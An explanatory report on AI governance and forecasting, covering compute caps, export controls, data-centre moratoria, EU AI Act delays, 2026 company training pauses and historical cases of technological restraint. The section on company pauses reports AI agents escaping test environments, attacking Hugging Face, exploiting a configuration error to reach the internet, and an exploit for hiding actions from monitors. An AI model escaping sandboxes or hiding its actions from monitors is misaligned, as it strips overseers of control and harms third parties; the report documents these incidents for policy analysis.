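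In their example of a company without a cap, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and another 2% to serving customers whose data the company then trains on. Serving customers takes 19% in total, including that 2%. In a second example, the total for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, and the share serving customers rises to 51%. The company therefore keeps using its chips and earns more from them in the short run.

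Larsen and Dean belong to the AI Futures Project, which simulates AI progress with its AI Futures Model. The model follows earlier simulations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that these split research into many tasks and estimated how many of them AI could automate at each level of capability. The automated share, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI researchers then determined research effort. A cap lowers both kinds of compute, and the delay is how much later the simulation reaches a milestone with the cap than without it.

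AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes the group's assumptions for a similar policy. The policy required companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, which left 5% for capabilities. The group added another 5% to the capabilities share because some of the safety research would also improve capabilities. It applied the limits from when AI could fully automate software engineering, and used the median parameter values of two of its forecasters.

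The proportional rule provides a rough check on the one-year estimate. Cutting research's share of the company's compute from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, its research compute returns to its old level after about 19 months. If total compute grows 4.2-fold a year, this takes about 12 months. The company would keep the algorithms it already had, so the delay would build up gradually to that length. Larsen and Dean's estimate is therefore plausible even if AI doesn't soon speed up its own research, though the 66% comes from an example and not from any company's accounts.

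Such a cap mainly changes timing, because research compute then grows at the same rate as before from a lower starting point. A cap that tightened every year would slow that growth. If the government removed the cap, research compute could jump back up almost at once, because the company would still have all its chips.

AI Futures Project notes that most of the extra time from a fixed share comes at relatively low levels of capability, although the group values time more later on. It also modelled a rule that would let companies use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research. This rule would allow faster progress at first but slow it more once AI did much of the research.

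Any of these limits would be hard to police. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any restriction on research by using unmonitored chips. It could also classify capabilities research as something else. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough under such pressure, but they argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

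Larsen and Dean think one year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up a more durable agreement. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. If they are right, the cap would measurably affect the trend but would not achieve its purpose.

### First arrival and spread

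A policy can delay the date when a developer first achieves a capability while bringing forward the date when many people can use or reproduce it. IFP, a US think tank, suggests moving compute and staff from risky automated research to inference and new applications to spread existing capabilities more quickly. Larsen and Dean's cap would also spread them more quickly, because more compute would go to serving customers.

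Falling costs spread capabilities even without such a policy. If each year chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency triples, the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls 4.2-fold a year.

| Years after the first model | Cost of an equivalent training run |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 1 | $24 million |
| 2 | $5.7 million |
| 3 | $1.3 million |
| 4 | $320,000 |
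| 5 | $77,000 |

A law that restricted a capability to a few licensed companies would have to cover more and more organisations, because a well-funded start-up could afford the training run after two years and many small businesses could after five.

Under a ceiling set in FLOP, developers can train better models only by improving their algorithms, not by using cheaper chips. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so training an equivalent model under a ceiling of 10^25 would require a 50-fold gain in efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, that takes about three and a half years. The ceiling would thus delay such capabilities rather than prevent them, unless it also slowed research. By Whitfill and colleagues' equations, a limit on experimental compute would slow research, because experiments make algorithms more efficient.

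### How far open-weight models lag

Capabilities spread faster than the cost table suggests. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. This lag roughly indicates how far behind open-weight models are, because most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. The lag for all open-weight models could differ, since some of the best Chinese models may be closed and some open-weight models come from other countries.

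China's lag behind the US in AI capabilities is surprisingly short given how much less compute it has. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US compute advantage at about nine to one, and 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly sixteen to one. If capabilities depended only on each country's own compute, and that compute grew 2.5-fold a year, China would be two and a half to three years behind. National totals don't show how much compute any single developer has for research, but the difference is too large to ignore.

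Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers are following American ones, which is easier than leading. They can use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US so closely. If the leading American models were delayed, Chinese and open-weight models would probably be delayed too, because their developers would have less to copy.

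The cost table differs from the measured lag because it shows when a developer with little money could train a model with an old capability from scratch, while the lag shows how soon well-funded competitors catch up. Once one of those competitors publishes its model's parameters, other people don't need to train an equivalent. They only need enough chips to run it, which can still be expensive for the largest models.

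The table can also understate the difficulty of independent training, because it includes the cost of one successful training run but not of staff, data or failed experiments. In one test, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. On that assumption, a developer that had to rediscover the methods might spend many times the cost of the final run. The most efficient methods may also remain company secrets or require a stronger model to learn from.

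A steady 4.2-fold annual fall in price is uncertain too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. With the same gain from chips, the $100 million run would cost about $600,000 after five years at the low end, instead of $77,000. At the high end, the calculated price would be less than a dollar, which is absurd because no one could keep finding such savings for five years.

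## What laws, export controls and company pauses have changed so far

Whitfill and colleagues used models to calculate delays, as did Larsen and Dean. By December 2026, governments and companies had taken enough steps for forecasters to check some effects directly. The US government had restricted chip exports for four years, Texas had stopped connecting new data centres to its grid, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed training.

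Laws, export controls and company pauses can affect how fast AI develops, where it is developed, who has access to the models or what people may use them for. The size of the effect depends on what would have happened without them. For example, even a strict ban on a data centre has no effect if nobody could have financed it.

### Four years of chip export controls

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that handles export licences, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the rules over the next two years, but policy has gone back and forth since. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long-term trend towards wider controls that has come "in fits and starts".

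| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to 2024 | BIS restricts sales of advanced chips to China, then tightens the limits |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some trained models |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce that rule |
| 2025 | The Trump administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China |
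| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires licences for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies and for chip exports to five more countries |

The administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule before its main obligations took effect (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). A ten-year forecast that included the rule in January 2025 would have been out of date by May. By contrast, the November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS made it public.

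The early controls changed where Chinese companies got their compute. A 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for" a company with headquarters in China, but didn't explicitly say whether the ban covered renting out computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

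The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of 750.

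At 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about five months, but one the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to train a modest model without triggering the rule, but far too few for a frontier model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so nobody can measure the rule's effect yet.

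Some buyers have evaded the controls. A US indictment describes smugglers using hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China, according to wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls provide no way to check who ends up with a chip after it is sold.

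The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models which suggest developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The US has never allowed Nvidia to sell these chips to China. But the patterns can't show how many chips the developers had, or whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

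### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

A Chinese developer that could buy only the H20, Nvidia's export-compliant chip, would get about a third of the compute that the same budget would buy in H100s. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that puts the developer about 14 months behind where it would otherwise be.

Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months, for all reasons combined. Export controls have therefore probably delayed them by less than that, unless China would otherwise have taken the lead. Chinese companies presumably offset the rest of the controls' effect by renting and smuggling chips, training models more efficiently and copying American methods.

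The handicap could grow, because a limit tied to a particular chip gets stricter as other chips improve. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. If Chinese buyers could get nothing better while performance per dollar elsewhere rose by 49% a year, they would fall behind by another factor of seven in five years. How large the handicap gets depends on China's own chipmakers, since buyers will switch once domestic chips are better value.

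The main argument against the controls rests on that possibility. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, which warns that Chinese companies are designing American parts out of their products, weakening the controls as a long-term barrier. It also cites a Brookings Institution article which argues that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. DeepSeek is the usual example. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company built its V3 and R1 models with H800s, chips that Nvidia had adapted to an earlier version of the rules.

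The efficiency argument is the weaker of the two. American developers also gain from saving compute and can read the methods DeepSeek publishes, so efficient training doesn't close the gap by itself.

The argument about self-sufficiency is harder to judge. Chinese companies still depended on American chips in late 2026. They bought $2.4 billion of licensed Nvidia products in the quarter to 25 October, despite a 25% US tariff, so domestic chips were probably not as good. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or a ninth of the computing power of the New Carlisle data centre. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". But this evidence is about the present, and the critics are worried about the 2030s. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national aim by 2015, so it would have built up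 its industry even without the controls. No one knows how many years the controls will take off that process.

Nvidia's decision to stop licensed AI chip sales to China shows how hard it is to attribute an outcome to a rule. The government had not withdrawn its permission, so a forecaster who followed only the regulations would have expected the sales to continue. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Her predecessor, the main advocate of selling to China, had resigned days earlier in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

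The controls don't seem to have slowed chip development worldwide. Another CSIS study, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

### An export order that cut off everyone

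In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, even one in the United States, access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department that users could get round the models' safeguards.

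Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so on 12 June it disabled both models for everyone. About 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos back two weeks later. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and to work with the government on future releases, as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

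The order had the clearest measured effect of any policy here, because the models were available before it, unavailable during it and available again afterwards. It changed access for less than three weeks and probably had little effect on the pace of development, since Anthropic still had the models. The lasting change may be the agreement about future releases, though its effect will be much harder to observe.

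### Data-centre permits and power

In August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections to the state's power grid until officials finished an energy audit. Texas had previously encouraged the industry. The state accounts for 25–30% of the US data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, so its pause matters more than most.

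In November Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called for an immediate moratorium. Gordon Johnson, the founder of the investment adviser GLJ Research, told CBS News that her victory could stall 13 gigawatts of new capacity. That is about twelve times New Carlisle's capacity, and would be over $400 billion of investment at New Carlisle's costs.

Johnson's figure overstates the effect of the election, though, because Abbott had already imposed the pause. As Johnson himself says, Hinojosa only has to keep it in place. The election therefore matters to the extent that she keeps the pause longer than Abbott would have, and she doesn't take office until January 2027. The contrast with the outgoing governor is clearer in Georgia, the third-largest market, where Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has promised an executive order to pause new construction.

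Voters also decided dozens of local measures. Landes cites about 33 restrictive measures passed, which seems to be an early count. CBS News reported 37 the day after the election, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) later reported 44, 21 of them in Ohio. Only Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, voted for a data centre.

Most of these communities are small. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on 47 measures in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure. They write for More Perfect Union, a campaigning news outlet, and their totals don't quite agree with each other, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

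A company that loses a local vote can try another town, but a state moratorium leaves it fewer alternatives. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned US capacity is in states that back a pause. If US computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, blocking all new capacity in those states for that year would reduce growth to about 1.9-fold, assuming no company moved its project elsewhere. The country would then be roughly four months behind where it would have been without the pause. A one-year pause is unlikely to cause a longer delay than that. If the states renewed the pause every year, the growth rate would stay about 30% lower.

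The real effect is probably smaller, because some companies will build elsewhere and some of the blocked projects would have failed anyway. MacCarthy and Klaus suggest that companies may have planned far more data centres than the industry can support, in which case local opposition would mostly stop surplus projects. This is plausible after the market fall of November 2026. Stephen Dover, a strategist at the investment company Franklin Templeton, expects a slowdown but told CBS News that expansion would be tempered "a bit, but probably not a lot".

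Policies that encourage construction also seem to mainly affect where data centres are built. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the projected cost at nearly $3.3 billion. The exemption could easily persuade a company to choose Texas over another state, but its cost is less than half a percent of what the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. James Talarico, a newly elected senator from Texas, wants to end the exemption.

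More restrictions on data centers are likely. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that, of 34 newly elected governors with documented positions, 35% supported a ban or moratorium and another 59% supported some regulation. Slade and colleagues count only six governors in favour of a moratorium, about half as many, so the two must define support differently. Supporting a moratorium in a campaign is also easier than turning away the investment in office.

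### A date in law can move

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its main duties due to start later. From 2 August 2026, companies were to meet requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight for AI in "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date was 2 August 2027.

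The EU later amended the Act to postpone both dates, although they had looked like good candidates for predetermined elements because the law had passed and its timetable was published. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

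A legislature with enough votes can change a legal date before it arrives, and sometimes afterwards, whereas nobody can stop the flood in Wack's example in time. The date in the Act was therefore a forecast that would hold only if the EU left the law unchanged.

Other evidence was a better guide to the delay than the text of the law. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed to comply, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement. By then a forecaster could reasonably have doubted the deadline, given that the standards were still missing.

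The same test gives a different result over a shorter period. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state legislature doesn't normally meet again until after that date, so by early December the start date was nearly fixed, although a court could still intervene. It is much less certain that the Act will still be in force in 2036, especially if Congress overrides state AI laws.

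The EU delayed the Act's high-risk duties by 16 months but did not remove them. That delay would hardly matter to a forecast for 2036 unless the EU repeated it. The same amendment also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

None of these laws has yet had a measurable effect on the pace of frontier AI. The EU's high-risk duties and New York's RAISE Act haven't taken effect, and Illinois's law on audits of AI developers is too new to have shown results. Their effect may be modest once they apply, because the largest developers already publish safety plans, partly to comply with California law, and neither the EU duties nor the RAISE Act limits the compute in a training run. Audits could change more if they find problems that companies would otherwise have missed or not disclosed.

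### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its training twice and dropped a planned release, and Anthropic postponed a training run.

| Step | Trigger | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses the training that prepares its latest models for release (August) | Agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | Two weeks | Over |
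| OpenAI stops training and internal use of its most capable models (September) | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | 11 days | Over; training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task | No end date | OpenAI sells a newer model, GPT-6.2 |
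| Anthropic postpones initial training of its next model from November | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety in August, Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). During an 11-day pause in training in September, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

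These pauses were short even for a fast-moving field. If the time horizon doubles every four months, stopping all progress for 11 days would make the horizon at any later date about 6% shorter than otherwise, and stopping for six weeks would make it about 21% shorter. Both figures are upper limits, because neither company stopped everything. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time.

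However, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks of work in late 2026 produce about as much improvement as twelve weeks did in late 2025. Amodei has also said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January.

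Moving staff may matter more than the delay itself. UA.News reports that Anthropic has transferred dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and is transferring more than 100 other employees. If they stay in their new roles, the effect will last beyond January. Nobody outside the company can say how much their absence slows capabilities research, particularly when AI does a growing share of it.

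Anthropic also controls most of the evidence for the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic kept releasing new products throughout the autumn. But it also cites the best corroboration, which is that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus in late October, before selling shares to the public, that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

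It is also uncertain whether OpenAI would have paused anyway. Its agents had attacked another company and later got past a barrier that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Many companies would have stopped to repair their systems after that, whatever their views on the pace of AI. Outsiders have confirmed only part of the repair work. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

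OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 mostly affected which model customers got. By early December the company was offering Astra and Sol 6.2 models, according to The Standard, about two months after 6.1's planned release. The decision therefore did little to change the long-term trend, though it may have kept an unreliable model from the public.

### Promises and what companies did

Written commitments have predicted these pauses poorly. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A forecaster who relied on the old policy in 2025 would have overestimated how firmly Anthropic had bound itself.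 Because American companies were rarely more than a few months apart in November, a forecaster using the new policy might have expected no delay that month.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord recommended steps similar to Anthropic's earlier promise to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI had promised to match this before it signed. The accord therefore seems to have added little for those two companies, and there is no sign yet that it has had an effect on the other signatories.

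Outside evaluators can improve safety with or without the accord. METR and Redwood found the monitoring exploit in a pilot review, and OpenAI says it has patched the flaw. Such fixes don't necessarily change the pace of development. Evaluators could affect the pace only if someone had the power to stop a training run over their findings, and Amodei wants Congress to create that power. On the same day as his essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans, but neither proposal is law.

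### An untested kind of policy

No government has enforced a limit on the size of a training run, and no group of governments has agreed to one. Each restriction has applied to some countries, towns or companies while others carried on. This is probably one reason the measured effects are mostly changes in location and access, and short delays. These effects are little evidence of what a binding international limit would do, because it would leave developers with fewer places to move to and fewer rivals to worry about.

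The small effects to date are weak evidence that the worldwide trend in training compute is effectively fixed, because they come from limited measures observed over one to four years. The effect of a binding treaty has not been measured directly, so a forecaster who gives one a real chance by 2036 has to estimate its effect from models and from how existing controls leak.

| Instrument | What it changed | Size so far | Strength of evidence |
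|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Where China gets compute and how much; probably the pace of Chinese AI | A delay probably shorter than six and a half months | Strong that they restrict supply, weak on the delay |
| Export order on two Anthropic models | Access | Less than three weeks for most users | Strong |
| Texas grid pause | Timing, perhaps location | Up to 13 gigawatts at risk | Weak; one analyst's estimate |
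| Local votes on data centres | Location | About 44 restrictive measures passed | Strong on the votes, weak on total US capacity |
| Texas tax exemption | Probably location | A tax saving of up to $3.3 billion | Weak |
| EU amendment to the AI Act | Start of duties for high-risk uses | 12 to 16 months later | Strong on the dates, none yet on the effects |
| New York and Illinois laws | Disclosure and audits | Nothing measurable yet | None yet |
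| OpenAI's training pauses | Timing | Two weeks, then 11 days | Moderate; mostly OpenAI's own account |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Access | A newer model on sale about two months later | Moderate |
| Anthropic's training delay | Timing | At least six weeks, not yet over | Moderate; Anthropic's account and its prospectus |
| White House accord | Nothing measurable yet | None known | None yet |

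## Whether competition makes AI development unstoppable

Many people think a binding limit on AI development could never work. They say that if the United States held back, China would go ahead, and if both held back, someone else would take the lead. This claim goes further than a forecast, based on past trends, that companies will probably keep building more capable models. It means that companies will do so even if most of the world wants them to stop. If the people who call AI unstoppable are right, the arrival of very capable AI is effectively fixed, and laws can at most affect who builds it first.

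### How rivals could take the choice away

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, made a careful version of this argument in 2015. He was responding to scholars who had studied inventions in detail, found people making choices at every stage, and concluded that technology doesn't drive history. Dafoe accepts that people choose, but he thinks competition determines which choices last, because a society needs resources to survive and a neighbour with a more powerful technology may outproduce or conquer it. He made the same argument to 80,000 Hours in 2025, saying that technology "merely opens the door" and that military and economic competition "forces us through".

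Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 17th century, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, though historians dispute how far guns really disappeared. Protected by the sea, Japan stayed largely closed for more than 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon to force it to trade. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and a new government began copying Western industry. Dafoe thinks the Japanese had a real choice, but only while stronger countries left them alone.

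Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad make a related argument about states in general in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of new technology when competition between states is intense, because they fear attack or coercion. They also point out that most states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad, which limits what evidence about adoption can show about AI. Perry could threaten Japan because the United States already had steamships. Neither argument shows that someone must be the first to build a technology even if the few countries able to do so agree not to.

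In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on rivalry. He suggests, in his technological completion conjecture, that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Funding one field rather than another can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but general progress eventually makes neglected capabilities so easy to develop that even a tiny effort succeeds.

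A ban on AI research alone would not break Bostrom's condition, because other science would continue. Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop it. The conjecture also gives no dates. Bostrom compares the future to a journey on which we can predict where a traveller will be after five hours but not after one.

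The two arguments together need about five premises, and they don't all apply to the next ten years.

| Premise | Period it concerns |
|---|---|
| More capable AI gives its owners a large military or economic advantage | Both the decade and the long run |
| Once one group has it, rivals must adopt it or lose out | Both, though Japan held out for two centuries |
| At least one group able to build it will refuse to hold back | The decade, if true of today's few leading developers |
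| Better chips and algorithms will let more and more groups build it | Mostly the long run |
| Every agreement to hold back fails in the end | Only the long run |

The last premise is far weaker over ten years. An agreement with a 3% chance of collapsing each year has a 74% chance of lasting a decade but only a 5% chance of lasting a century. Someone could reasonably believe that every AI treaty will fail eventually and still expect one to outlast 2036. Anyone claiming that AI development is unstoppable this decade would have to argue that governments can't reach an agreement in time, or that it would collapse within a few years.

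### Technologies that people left alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure, however small, as irresistible, and to count a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. She thinks people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces driving it are weaker than most people assume.

She lists technologies that she thinks are valuable but that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms paused their own work and then ruled out certain experiments. Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed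 in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, when infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has collected cases of greater military importance. American, British and Soviet planners all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas argues that historians undercount such decisions because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace in the historical record. When people do notice such a decision, they often assume that the weapon would never have worked.

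Both lists show that restraint happens, but not how often it happens when a technology is feasible, valuable and wanted by rivals, because neither list includes the technologies that people pursued in those circumstances. In some cases, people may have held back more because the technology was expensive or not useful than out of caution. Maas notes that nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky, and Grace wonders whether chemical weapons "just aren't useful". Cases with a clear incentive to build the technology, or a clear forecast that it would be built, are a better test of restraint.

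### Nuclear weapons and Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. A country whose rival had the bomb had a strong reason to want its own, which is the incentive Dafoe describes. More than 60 years later, nine countries have nuclear weapons. By Maas's count, governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

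Kennedy based his forecast on attempts to control nuclear weapons failing, but governments then made considerable efforts to control them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons don't divert material to make them. The United States also protected allies that might otherwise have wanted a bomb, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes.

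The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had less effect than its long list of members suggests. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so the countries that most wanted nuclear weapons mostly stayed outside. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence for the treaty's effect, because they had started work on weapons and then stopped. Governance probably explains a good part of the gap between the nine countries that have nuclear weapons and the 25 that Kennedy warned of, though some of his candidates might never have paid for a bomb. Governance did much less to restrain the countries that were already armed, and the world's total number of warheads kept rising until 1986.

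### Ozone, cloning and germ weapons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Producers had strong commercial reasons to continue, and a country that stopped making CFCs on its own would have lost sales to other countries.

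The Montreal Protocol of 1987 reversed that incentive. It restricted members' trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out risked losing its markets. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. Governance explains most of the decline, because production fell on the treaty's schedule. The switch was also fairly cheap, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could profit from selling the substitutes.

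Human reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person, looked close in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Several people promised a human clone within a few years. Nobody has confirmed one since, although Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries ban the practice, but the United States has no federal ban and a 2005 UN declaration is not binding, so law explains only part of the restraint. Dolly was also the only success in 277 attempts, a failure rate doctors would consider unacceptable in human pregnancies, and few people want a clone.

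Grace thinks that genetic changes to humans are a harder case for people who believe competition makes a technology unstoppable, because such changes could make a country more competitive and yet hardly anyone pursues them. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies, his own government imprisoned him. But a country would have to wait at least twenty years for the children to grow up before it gained any advantage, so competition puts little pressure on governments to act now.

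Biological weapons are the clearest failure. The United States gave up its own in 1969, partly because officials doubted their military value and already had nuclear weapons. A convention signed in 1972 banned them for all its members but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

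The convention may have discouraged other countries, but it didn't stop the Soviet government, which most wanted the weapons. Dafoe's argument fits the Soviet decision better than the American response. American officials suspected cheating for years but did not restart their own offensive programme, presumably because they still saw little use for one. When a rival adopts a technology, others face pressure to follow only if it gives the rival an advantage they need to match.

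### The conditions that made restraint last

The cases differ in how many suppliers there were, how easily others could detect cheating, whether users had a substitute, and how much armies wanted the technology.

| | Suppliers | Detecting cheating | Substitute | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Few sources of bomb material | Fairly easy at large plants | An ally's protection, for some | Very high |
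| CFCs | A few large companies dominated | Easy, from air samples | Good and affordable | Negligible |
| Human cloning | Many capable laboratories | Hard before a birth | Other fertility treatments | None for decades |
| Biological weapons | Many capable laboratories | Very hard | Nuclear weapons, for the largest powers | Disputed |
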